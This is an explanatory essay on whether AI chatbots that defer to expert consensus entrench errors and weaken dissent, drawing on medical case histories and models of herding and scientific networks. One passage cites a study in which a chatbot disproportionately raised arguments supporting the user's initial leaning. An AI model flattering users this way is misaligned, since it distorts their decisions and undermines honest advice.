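# The risk that widespread AI deference to experts entrenches error and suppresses dissent

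## What is the worry about AI systems that defer to experts?

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, and on most factual topics the answers match the views of experts and official institutions. This gives people good information when the experts are right, but critics worry about the long-run effects when the experts are wrong. A great many people then receive the same mistake at once, anyone who argues against it finds fewer listeners, and the mistake may survive longer than it otherwise would. This worry applies even to a chatbot that reproduces its sources faithfully, so it is separate from the better-known problem of chatbots inventing facts.

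### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large statistical model of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word and adjusting it after each guess. This step makes the model more likely to produce claims that appear often in the collection than claims that appear rarely, but it doesn't test whether any of them are true.

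The next stage, post-training, uses ratings and rules to teach the model how to answer. People or other models grade sample answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind that gets high grades. If the graders mark down answers that contradict a health agency, the model will come to agree with health agencies. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model. The answer then depends a good deal on which documents the search ranks first.

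Each stage can tilt toward the prevailing view, and the tilt can grow from one stage to the next. Suppose nine texts in ten assert something and the tenth denies it. A model that learned those proportions perfectly would give the assertion a probability of 90%. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, points out that a common way to turn probabilities into words is to always pick the most probable next word. The model would then make the assertion in every answer. If the software instead drew words at random, in proportion to their probability, the minority claim would appear about one time in ten.

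Consensus-anchored answering is a model's policy or tendency of answering factual questions with the prevailing expert or institutional view. A developer may choose it deliberately, or it may be an unplanned result of training. Deference means adopting a view because a trusted source holds it, without weighing the evidence oneself. With chatbots, it can happen twice, first when the model's answer follows the experts and again when the user follows the model, often without seeing which experts the answer relies on.

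### Evidence, expert consensus and official advice

People who appeal to "the science" may mean the evidence, expert consensus, or an institutional position. The evidence is the observations and experimental results that bear on a question. Expert consensus is the view most qualified specialists hold after looking at that evidence. An institutional position is what an official body says publicly, which may lag behind the specialists' view or differ from it.

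Official advice can go beyond the evidence or lag behind it, as advice on peanuts shows. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergy to keep peanuts from them until the age of three. The evidence for this was thin, and the Academy withdrew the advice in 2008. In February 2015, a British trial of 640 high-risk infants found that those who ate peanut regularly from infancy were about 80% less likely to be allergic to it at age five than those who avoided it. Within months the main societies of allergists and paediatricians had endorsed early feeding, but the formal American guideline recommending it didn't come out until January 2017.

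A chatbot that repeated the Academy's advice in 2005 would have reported the institution's position correctly and, for many of the children concerned, made an allergy more likely. In 2016, a chatbot that followed the specialists would have given better advice than one that waited for the formal guideline. So "defer to the experts" is an incomplete instruction, and the quality of a chatbot's advice depends heavily on how a developer completes it. Official advice also includes judgements that evidence alone cannot settle, about how much risk is acceptable and how simple a rule must be for tired parents to follow it.

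### The argument, step by step

The critics' case has six premises.

1. Language models mostly repeat prevailing expert and institutional views.
2. A few models serve very many people.
3. Experts are sometimes wrong, and sometimes nearly all of them are wrong together.
4. Dissent helps to expose their errors.
5. When models defer, dissent becomes rarer, less visible or more costly to the dissenter.
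6. Model-written text enters the record from which later models and later people learn.

Critics conclude that mistaken views take longer to revise with models that defer to experts than they would without them. Some also fear lock-in, where a belief becomes so dominant that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it, but the argument does not depend on that stronger prediction.

All six premises are empirical claims, and each could turn out to be false. The second is the easiest to check. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), up from the 900 million that CTV News gives for late February. A month later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion, but described it as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include products besides ChatGPT. Google's chief executive,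 Sundar Pichai, put the Gemini app at one billion monthly users in October, as reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Adding the two companies' totals would count many people twice, since many use both products. The totals also don't show how many users ask factual questions rather than ask for help with letters or code. Still, it is hard to think of an earlier reference work that so many people consulted every week.

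Premise 1 needs a qualification, because chatbots defer to experts but also tend to side with the person asking, a tendency known as sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, analysed roughly 10,000 exchanges between people and a chatbot about economic and social decisions. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A person with an unorthodox opinion may therefore get more encouragement than premise 1 suggests. However, experts had taken no collective position on most of those decisions, and a model may side with the user less where the textbooks all agree.

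The argument depends most on premise 5. Without it, the first three premises establish only that many people will share some errors, which was also true of school textbooks. Chatbots become a distinct threat if they also weaken the process that finds those errors, which they might do in several ways. A student who quickly gets an answer presented as settled may never read the literature that records the doubts about it. An answer that omits the minority position hides it from people who would have taken it seriously. And a dissenter with a good case must now persuade editors, funders and patients who have all heard the opposite from the same source. Reasoning without data can show little more than that each of these effects is plausible.

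Premise 2 can also be used against the conclusion. If a few models serve everyone, a correction to those models reaches everyone within days, whereas a new edition of a textbook might take years to displace the old one. A defender of chatbots can therefore argue that they will speed up the correction of mistakes. The critics' best answer is that correcting the models is quick once specialists have changed their minds, but the delay usually comes before that, while dissenters are trying to persuade them.

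Calling the slower revision a harm that outweighs the benefits involves a value judgment. A dissenter is a qualified person who argues against the prevailing view, whether right or wrong, and whatever slows down the dissenters who are right will also slow down those who are wrong. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many patients would have to be spared a quack remedy this year to make up for a mistaken guideline that lasts five years longer. They could also disagree about whether fairness entitles a qualified dissenter to a hearing, apart from any good it does.

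### Early statements of the worry

Most of these premises were published before ChatGPT existed. Weidinger and colleagues finished their survey in the summer of 2021, with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in mind, and were concerned first with social norms. A model trained on the language of one period reproduces that period's assumptions. English speakers used to refer to an unnamed doctor or lawyer as "he" by default and have largely stopped. A model trained before that change would keep producing the older usage, and if enough people wrote with its help, the change might slow down. The survey also argues that a model nobody updates fixes in place what people knew when its training text was collected.

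The same survey treats presenting a majority opinion as fact as a special case of misinformation, and it explains why models are prone to this. GPT-3 tended to give common answers over correct ones. Asked for a fact whose true answer was an obscure Namibian town, it might well produce "America". True accounts can be scarce in the training text for reasons unrelated to their merit. People may have passed them on by word of mouth or written them in a language with few readers, or a censor may have removed them. The survey also outlines the loop in premise 6, in which models influence how people write and that writing trains the next models.

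Some of these concerns have held up better than others. The paper listed the exclusion of people who fall outside the norm as an observed risk, but described the narrowing of public debate and the loop as possible if models came into very wide use. It acknowledged that it did not consider the benefits of language models. It also reported that training on newer text partly remedied outdated knowledge, whereas larger models did no better on text from a later period. Retrieval now also helps keep models current. But both remedies update a model to whatever view prevails today, so they don't help dissenters who have not yet persuaded others.

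The 2021 survey is also hard to read as a criticism of deference to experts, because the majority views it describes are those most common in text, and text often contains popular errors. Larger models of that generation did worse than smaller ones on a test of false claims. Training a model to prefer expert sources is one way to correct this, so the deference that critics now object to is partly a response to an earlier criticism.

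Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, addresses dissent more explicitly in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, an essay on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere. Slater argues that the effort to stop chatbots from inventing things has drawn attention away from what happens when they repeat things. One danger is homogeneity. Slater cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which access to ChatGPT made individual users more creative on average but reduced the variety of ideas across the group. If the best people in a small field all ask the same program the same question, many of them will start out pursuing the same ideas.

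Another danger is that orthodox readings go unchallenged. Slater gives the example of John Stuart Mill. Many philosophy books describe Mill as a maximising consequentialist, someone who thinks that everyone ought always to do whatever has the best results, and chatbots repeat the description. But in *Utilitarianism*, Mill wrote that there are things we wish people would do and yet admit they are not bound to do, which conflicts with that description. Slater allows that the usual reading may be right and that Mill may merely have been careless. Even then, a researcher who takes the reading as settled never considers the alternative.

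Slater gives a deliberately trivial example of how a false belief could become entrenched. In July 2025, ChatGPT denied that the phrase "Beam us up, Scotty" occurs anywhere in Star Trek, although it occurs in the animated series. A researcher who already believed the error, and who would once have checked the scripts, might now ask the chatbot and become more certain. This is weak evidence because it is a single test, and Slater concedes that the mistake may have come from a faulty source or from the model overgeneralizing a true claim about the original series. But the essay does describe a mechanism that researchers can test, in which people ask a chatbot instead of checking the original and feel that they have verified the claim.

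### Why developers favour deference

There is a strong case for AI systems to base their answers on expert consensus. An ordinary user who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together cannot understand the pharmacology research, so the specialists' view is the best guide available. The developer is in a similar position, because it faces far more questions than its staff could check individually.

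It is hard for a model to do better than the experts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the prevailing expert view is right on 95 questions out of 100, so a model that simply repeats it scores 95. Now suppose the model departs from that view on ten questions where it finds the contrary case persuasive. Even if it catches three of the experts' five errors, it gets the other seven questions wrong where the experts were right, and its score drops to 91. Departing from the experts raises the score only if more than half of the departures are correct, which is difficult when the experts are wrong one time in twenty. It is easier on questions that specialists have studied little or still dispute, and it gets easier as models become better at judging evidence.

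Deference also has practical advantages. If a model is trained on a rule such as "follow the relevant specialists", its developer can test its answers against what those specialists say. A model that weighs every question afresh can also be persuaded by a polished but bad argument.

Some indirect experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's advice helps people on average. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, which included dividing up an investment portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain relative to the normal spread of people's answers. Across all the tasks, people who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer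 together. The narrowing was larger when the chatbot stated more objective facts, which suggests that people were learning something. But the experiment did not test deference to an expert consensus, and a critic can read the same narrowing as a loss of variety. Convergence is good on questions with a known answer, but critics fear it will happen on questions where the accepted answer is wrong.

Greater accuracy does not remove the worry either. Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it heavily and be unprepared for its errors. The calculation about the 100 questions also treats the experts' score of 95 as fixed. Critics reply that experts reached that score partly because people kept challenging their wrong answers, so a policy that gives the best answers today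 could lower the experts' own score a generation from now.

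## How have expert errors been corrected, and what did dissenters contribute?

That reply assumes that experts stay accurate partly because dissenters challenge them. History only partly supports this assumption. Dissenters overturned the accepted explanation of stomach ulcers and helped change official advice on how COVID-19 spreads. But a conventional clinical trial corrected the mistaken advice about peanuts. And in South Africa, a government that listened to dissenters about AIDS withheld drugs that would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

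### Ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the early twentieth century, doctors blamed them on stress and diet. Later, they blamed stomach acid. Drugs that reduced acid healed many ulcers, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped treatment. In 1981 Barry Marshall, a trainee physician in Perth, Australia, started working with the pathologist Robin Warren, who had noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. The following year they tested 100 patients for the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*, they found it in 77% of the patients with stomach ulcers and in every patient with a duodenal ulcer.

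This evidence was suggestive, but only 13 of the patients had duodenal ulcers, and Marshall later wrote that specialists were never going to accept a revolution on that basis. In *Barry J. Marshall*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that journals rejected most of the work in 1984. Critics called the bacteria contaminants or harmless residents of the stomach. Marshall then infected himself with them and fell ill.

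The self-experiment, the best-known part of the story, showed only that the bacterium can inflame the stomach, not that it causes ulcers. The decisive evidence came from studies in which doctors cleared the infection and waited to see whether the ulcers returned. In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened an independent panel to weigh these studies. The panel reported in NIH's *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994) that clearing the infection cut the risk of another ulcer within a year to less than 10%. It advised antibiotics for every ulcer patient who carried the bacterium.

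That was more than eleven years after Marshall first presented the findings, in October 1982. There were good reasons for some of the delay, since most people with the bacterium never get an ulcer and nobody had an animal in which to reproduce the disease. A worse reason was the frequent claim that no one could replicate the results, although a doctor in England had isolated the organism in 1983. But Marshall also calls reports that he was alone "somewhat exaggerated". Researchers across Europe took up the work after a 1983 meeting in Brussels. Sceptics who ran tests also contributed to the correction, including three Americans who set out to disprove the hypothesis and became leaders in the field.

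Medical practice changed even more slowly than expert opinion. According to a timeline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 5% of ulcer patients received antibiotics in 1995. In surveys reported by the CDC, about 90% of physicians named the bacterium as the main cause of ulcers, yet primary-care doctors gave acid-reducing drugs to about half of first-time patients without testing for it. A chatbot that followed the NIH panel in 1995 would have given better advice than most patients were getting.

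Many accounts blame medicine's long failure to find the bacterium behind peptic ulcers on a 1954 study by the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who used an unsuitable method to look for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none. The story became a standard illustration for formal models of how a misleading result can spread through a community. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested it by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four of 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant of it. The search left out other languages and some papers that could not be obtained, but its results make it unlikely that Palmer's study was to blame. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and an operation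 that reduced acid seemed to work. A field can lose a correct idea without anyone suppressing it, because a rival idea offers a usable treatment.

### Airborne COVID-19

Specialists disagreed about how COVID-19 spreads. On 11 February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) told reporters that the new coronavirus was airborne, then took the word back and said he had meant droplets. On 28 March, the WHO announced on Twitter that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", according to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. Large droplets soon fall to the ground, so handwashing and keeping a distance give good protection. Aerosols are finer particles that hang in the air, so people need ventilation and better masks to protect themselves. The WHO and other agencies accepted aerosol spread only during certain medical procedures, and so, according to *How did we get here*, they recommended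 N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, to health workers only for those procedures.

Most members of the group that advised the WHO were clinicians with a background in hospital infections. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes them as experts in matters such as wound care, where droplets matter most and handwashing works. The paper criticizes them for engaging little with the evidence on aerosols. Researchers had found that the virus could survive in air for hours, while almost everyone who tried to grow it from surface samples had failed.

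Many of the dissenters studied air professionally. Jimenez, Marr and their colleagues, who wrote *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022), include chemists, engineers and indoor-air specialists. One of them, Lidia Morawska, helped lead the July 2020 open letter in which 239 scientists from 32 countries asked the WHO to revise its advice. The WHO answered that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage.

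The WHO then changed its wording in stages, though no single experiment forced it to. On 9 July 2020 it accepted that it could not rule out short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. At the end of April 2021 it wrote on its website that people could catch the virus by inhaling particles, and in December 2021 it finally used the word "airborne" there.

The WHO had some reason for caution in March 2020, since protective equipment was scarce and the evidence incomplete, but incomplete evidence didn't justify flatly denying that COVID-19 was airborne. A chatbot that followed the WHO would have repeated that denial to everyone who asked. Telling the chatbot to follow the specialists instead wouldn't have settled whether it should believe the infection-control clinicians or the aerosol scientists.

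### Peanuts

In 2000, American advice was to keep peanuts from high-risk infants. Britain's Department of Health had issued similar advice in 1998 and withdrew it in 2009, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. Such advice, which rested on expert opinion alone, probably contributed to the rise in peanut allergy, according to *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy*. The *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* report that the allergy affected 0.4% of American children in 1999 and about 2% in 2010. The timing alone can't show how much of the increase was due to the advice.

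Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as in Israel, where infants ate peanut much earlier, according to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*. This suggested that eating peanut early might prevent the allergy, but other differences between the countries might have explained the gap, so researchers set up a British trial, LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), which reported in 2015. They enrolled infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both, and excluded those who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. They randomly assigned the infants either to eat peanut at least three times a week or to avoid it. Rosário (2015), in *Early introduction of food to prevent food allergy*, reports that eating peanut early reduced the risk of allergy by 11 to 25 percentage points.

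Gideon Lack of King's College London, who led the trial, dissented from the prevailing advice, but he was a professor of paediatric allergy with public funding, not an outcast. By the time the results came out, the official bodies had already withdrawn their old advice but didn't know what to replace it with. Much of the remaining delay was the time the trial took, because the children had to reach the age of five. Deference could still have slowed this correction earlier if it had discouraged funders from paying for the trial or parents from enrolling their babies.

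### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Three cases cannot show how often established scientists hold back a field. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for this effect in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists ("stars") who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, they used software to find other papers on the same narrow topic and treated these as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared the change in these subfields after the death with the change over the same years in 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

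After a star scientist died, the number of papers by their past collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the subfield before, and their papers did unusually well. The number that reached the top 1% of all biomedical papers by citations rose by about 38%.

Little of this looks like deliberate gatekeeping by the stars. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders chose not to challenge an eminent scientist, and the influx was larger where the star had been more eminent. Surviving collaborators may have kept outsiders out more directly. Outsiders did not move in at all where many of these collaborators sat on grant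 panels, although this is a correlation and the estimate is imprecise.

None of this shows that the stars were wrong. The newcomers brought new ideas but seldom overturned the subfield's beliefs. Their total output of papers didn't rise, because they had moved over from other topics. The economists decline to say whether science gained overall. The useful finding for the argument about AI is that a dominant view can keep people out of a field even when nobody is blocking them.

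### When dissenters were wrong: HIV in South Africa

By the late 1980s, specialists overwhelmingly agreed that HIV causes AIDS, but Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denied it. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* describes how the idea that HIV does not cause AIDS reached Thabo Mbeki, soon to be president of South Africa, through a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training. Mbeki and his health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, later questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress the virus, were safe. At the time, one in five pregnant women in South Africa had HIV.

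Duesberg served on Mbeki's advisory panel, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* (2025) recounts that more than 5,000 scientists and clinicians responded with the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS, but that Mbeki's government did not change its position.

*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* reports the best-known estimate of the harm caused by the delay in treatment. Researchers compared the number of people who received antiretrovirals between 2000 and 2005 with the number a timely programme could reasonably have reached. They concluded that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives, and that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the state did not give their mothers a preventive drug. The exact figure depends on how quickly a willing government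 could have delivered treatment, but the harm is large under any plausible assumption.

### Mill's defence of mistaken dissent

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended dissenters whether they were right or wrong. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be mistaken, yet the opinion may be true. It may also be mostly false but contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never have to defend it forget the reasons for it and come to hold it as a prejudice. Eventually they no longer fully understand what it means.

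Denial that HIV causes AIDS pushed scientists to restate their case in public, but any understanding this added did not justify the loss of 330,000 lives. There was little left to learn by 2000, since combinations of antiretrovirals had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries from 1996 onwards.

Mill answers this well by pointing out that people can tolerate an opinion without acting on it. In the same chapter he accepts that governments must act on the truest opinions they can form, while leaving critics free to argue. South Africa could have let Duesberg publish and still handed out the drugs. So the case is a strong argument against letting dissenters set treatment policy, but a poor one for silencing them. It also exposes a weakness in Mill's argument. He pictures listeners who compare the two sides, but a frightened patient who hears a confident scientist call the drugs poisonous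 may stop taking them.

Mill also expected fewer questions to remain in dispute as knowledge grew. He regretted the loss of live opponents and wanted teachers to find a substitute, so that students would still have to face the strongest objections.

### Which dissenters people remember

Many people know Marshall's story because he won a Nobel Prize. Dissenters who turn out to be wrong are usually forgotten, so a list of famous dissenters is weak evidence of how likely a new one is to be right. Suppose 1,000 qualified people challenge well-established views and 20 of them are right. If later generations remember 15 of those 20 and only five of the other 980, then three-quarters of the remembered dissenters were right, compared with one in fifty of all those who dissented.

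Edward Rosenow argued early in the twentieth century that bacteria from the mouth caused ulcers, and he advised surgeons to remove the sites of infection. Radomski and colleagues report that others could not reproduce his results. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics long before Marshall did, but Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* judges that his data fell well short of a rigorous trial. Lykoudis looks like a visionary today because other people later produced the evidence, but doctors at the time had no reliable way to tell him from a crank.

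Selection also hides cases that would support the critics. If a dissenter was right but never persuaded anyone, the experts' error is still in the textbooks and nobody can count it.

### A thought experiment: asking a chatbot about ulcers in 1985

In 1985, a chatbot that followed expert consensus would have recommended an acid-reducing drug to a patient with a duodenal ulcer, warned that the ulcer might return, and mentioned surgery as an option if the drug failed. This would have been reasonable advice. Marshall had only just obtained funding for a controlled trial of antibiotics, and a chatbot that recommended every promising treatment at that stage would have sent many patients to useless or harmful ones. The patient would still have missed a cure, which is a real loss even if nobody could have been confident in the cure then.

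Suppose a young researcher asks the chatbot whether bacteria in the stomach are worth studying. It replies that acid causes ulcers, that the reported bacteria are probably contaminants, and that nobody has replicated the Perth results. The researcher picks another subject because of this answer. The claim about replication was false, but people in the field were repeating it.

This second answer could have delayed the correction. The patient's choice of drug had little effect on what specialists believed, although patients who demanded antibiotics later helped change practice. The discovery depended on someone deciding that the question was still open. Marshall was training in general medicine and had not absorbed what gastroenterologists took for granted. He spent six months tracing references back through library archives and found that earlier researchers had repeatedly reported spiral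 bacteria in the stomach.

A chatbot with good retrieval might also have shortened that search by producing much of Marshall's reading list in minutes, if the young researcher had asked it for every past report of bacteria in the stomach. Even if asked only the original question, it could have answered that most specialists blamed acid, that ulcers kept coming back after treatment, and that a group in England had found the same organism as the group in Perth. All of this was true in 1985, and the chatbot could have said it without rejecting the consensus.

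## Why can deference be right for each person and bad for the group?

The young researcher of 1985 who asked about stomach bacteria and then picked another subject made a reasonable choice. Most people who challenge specialists turn out to be wrong, and someone with only one career has good reason to trust them. But if every young researcher reasons this way, nobody tests the idea. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this problem, in which the group settles on the wrong answer even though everyone is honest and sensible.

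### How copying hides information

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. From what everybody knows, A has a 51% chance of being better. Each of 100 people also has a private hint about which is better, and the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, but it only cancels out the first person's, so the second person also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. The second person would have gone to A with either hint, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second, as is everyone after. All 100 people eat at A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

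Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this pattern an informational cascade. It begins when a person's best choice is to copy the people who chose earlier, whatever that person's own information suggests.

How often a cascade goes wrong is easy to calculate. Suppose people choose in turn between two treatments, with no prior reason to prefer either. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three. They can see earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone undecided follows their own signal.

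1. The first person has only one signal and follows it.
2. The second person can infer the first person's signal from the choice. If the second signal agrees, the choice is the same. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and the second person, being undecided, follows their own. Either way, the first two choices reveal the first two signals.
3. If those choices match, the third person should copy them. Even if the third signal points the other way, it cancels only one of the two, and the remaining one still makes the popular treatment the better bet by two to one.
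4. The third person would have copied regardless, so the choice tells the fourth person nothing. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.
5. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they differ, and the same odds apply to the next pair. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), or 20%. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is less than 2%.

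Copying helps the person who does it, because they would be wrong 33% of the time if they relied on their own signal. But the group has much more information than it uses. In the cascade, even the hundredth person's choice rests on the net evidence of two signals. If 101 people each voted according to their own signal, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

Even a little independence helps the group. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, undecided people toss a coin instead of following their own signal, which makes each choice a less reliable guide to what the chooser knew. If signals are right two times in three, the chance of a wrong cascade under their formula is 29%, only slightly below the one-in-three chance of error for a person deciding alone. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm that copiers do to everyone who chooses after them, and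 shows that a large group can do better if the first several people cannot see one another's choices. Extra rewards for being first to find the right answer, as in academic research, reduce herding but don't eliminate it.

People in laboratory experiments only partly follow the theory. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, paid volunteers to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from, and cascades often formed when the early guesses agreed. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their volunteers' choices better than the weighing of probabilities that the theory requires. Following one's own signal in this way is good for the group. The volunteers were judging people no better informed than themselves, though, and they might defer more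 readily to an adviser they thought was an expert.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when signals occasionally become public, each no more reliable than a single person's. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time if no signals become public, 86% if one per 1,000 people does, and 98% if ten do. So a wrong consensus of this kind can collapse quickly, provided someone produces new evidence and everyone sees it.

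### When scientists share their evidence

People in a cascade see what others chose but not why. If they could see all the earlier signals, enough contrary ones would change their minds. Scientists publish their data, so the cascade model describes them less well than it describes a doctor who knows what colleagues prescribe but has never read the trials.

Sharing data can also lead a group to settle on the wrong answer, because the evidence scientists get depends on what they decide to test. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their initial estimates of the chance that it is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each researcher tests the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times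 as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four researchers pool these results, even the most optimistic one's estimate falls from 66% to 46%. They all then use the old treatment, whose effects they already understand, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never learn that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the other discouraging result, their estimate would have fallen only to about 56%, and they would have tested the new treatment again.

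Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, 10,000 times for each arrangement, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a circle and each saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone also saw one central researcher's results. In the last, everyone saw everyone's results. The circle found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often. Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six people, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable. A run of bad luck in a sparse network discourages only a few people, and the rest keep testing.

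Correct findings also spread slowly in a sparse network. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, simulated 100 researchers. When everyone was connected, they settled on the better treatment 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. When they were connected in a circle, they always settled on it, but took 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the circle would need about 165 years and the fully connected group less than two. The extra time would prevent an error that the fully connected group makes less than 1% of the time.

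Stubbornness can preserve a range of views, as sparse communication does. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman gave the researchers strong initial opinions that a few results could barely shift. Full communication then became the most reliable arrangement, because bad luck no longer made everyone abandon the better option and the evidence still reached them all. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs disagreement to last long enough for a fair test of rival ideas, and then to end. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this to groups in general, arguing that inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks all help because they keep a group exploring several solutions for longer.

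### How hard does the problem have to be?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that sparse communication helps only in a small range of cases. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% shrank the circle's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it disappeared. The advantage also shrank as groups got larger and grew when researchers had fewer patients. Sparse communication therefore helps only when evidence is scarce or the treatments are nearly equal, and otherwise it just slows the group down.

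They add that even hard problems have better remedies. Researchers can keep testing an idea that looks unpromising, or a field can demand more data before it drops one, and both let everyone see all the evidence. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants scientists to know less about each other's work. It also fits the history of ulcers, which Zollman's model explains badly. Antibiotics reduced relapses so much that any decent trial would have shown it, and medicine took so long to adopt them because hardly anyone ran one.

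But Rosenstock and colleagues, like Zollman, gave their researchers randomly chosen opinions at the start. If opinions are spread evenly, about half the researchers begin by testing the new treatment, and the chance that nobody in a group of ten does is about one in a thousand. Suppose instead that all ten first consult the same adviser and adopt its estimate that the new treatment has a 30% chance of being better. In the model, all ten then use the old treatment, so they never get evidence about the new one, however good it is and however well they communicate. A shared adviser could therefore do harm well outside the narrow range in which sparse communication helps.

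Real scientists are less short-sighted than this. A 30% chance of a much better treatment is well worth a trial, and people often investigate ideas they think are probably wrong.

### Dividing the work

A field usually does best if some of its members pursue the less promising approach, even if they all agree on which approach is more likely to succeed. In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher called this problem "the division of cognitive labor" and explained why some members might pursue the less promising approach and why it is useful that they do.

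Suppose ten scientists face a problem that only one of two approaches can solve, and they all agree that the first has an 80% chance of being the right one. Five people on the right approach would find the answer 90% of the time, and ten would find it 95% of the time. If all ten take the first approach, they succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If they split evenly, five of them are certain to be on the right approach, so the group succeeds 90% of the time. Splitting works better because an approach that already has five people gains little from five more, while an approach with nobody on it gains a lot.

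Scientists who cared only about backing the likeliest theory would all choose the first approach, but ambition can lead some to choose the second. If all ten work on the first approach and share the credit for success equally, each can expect 7.6% of it. A scientist who switches to the second approach alone has a 0.2 × 0.4 chance, or 8%, of getting all the credit. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarize Kitcher's conclusion that self-interested, fame-seeking scientists may do better science than pure seekers of truth. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, made a similar case for the custom of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

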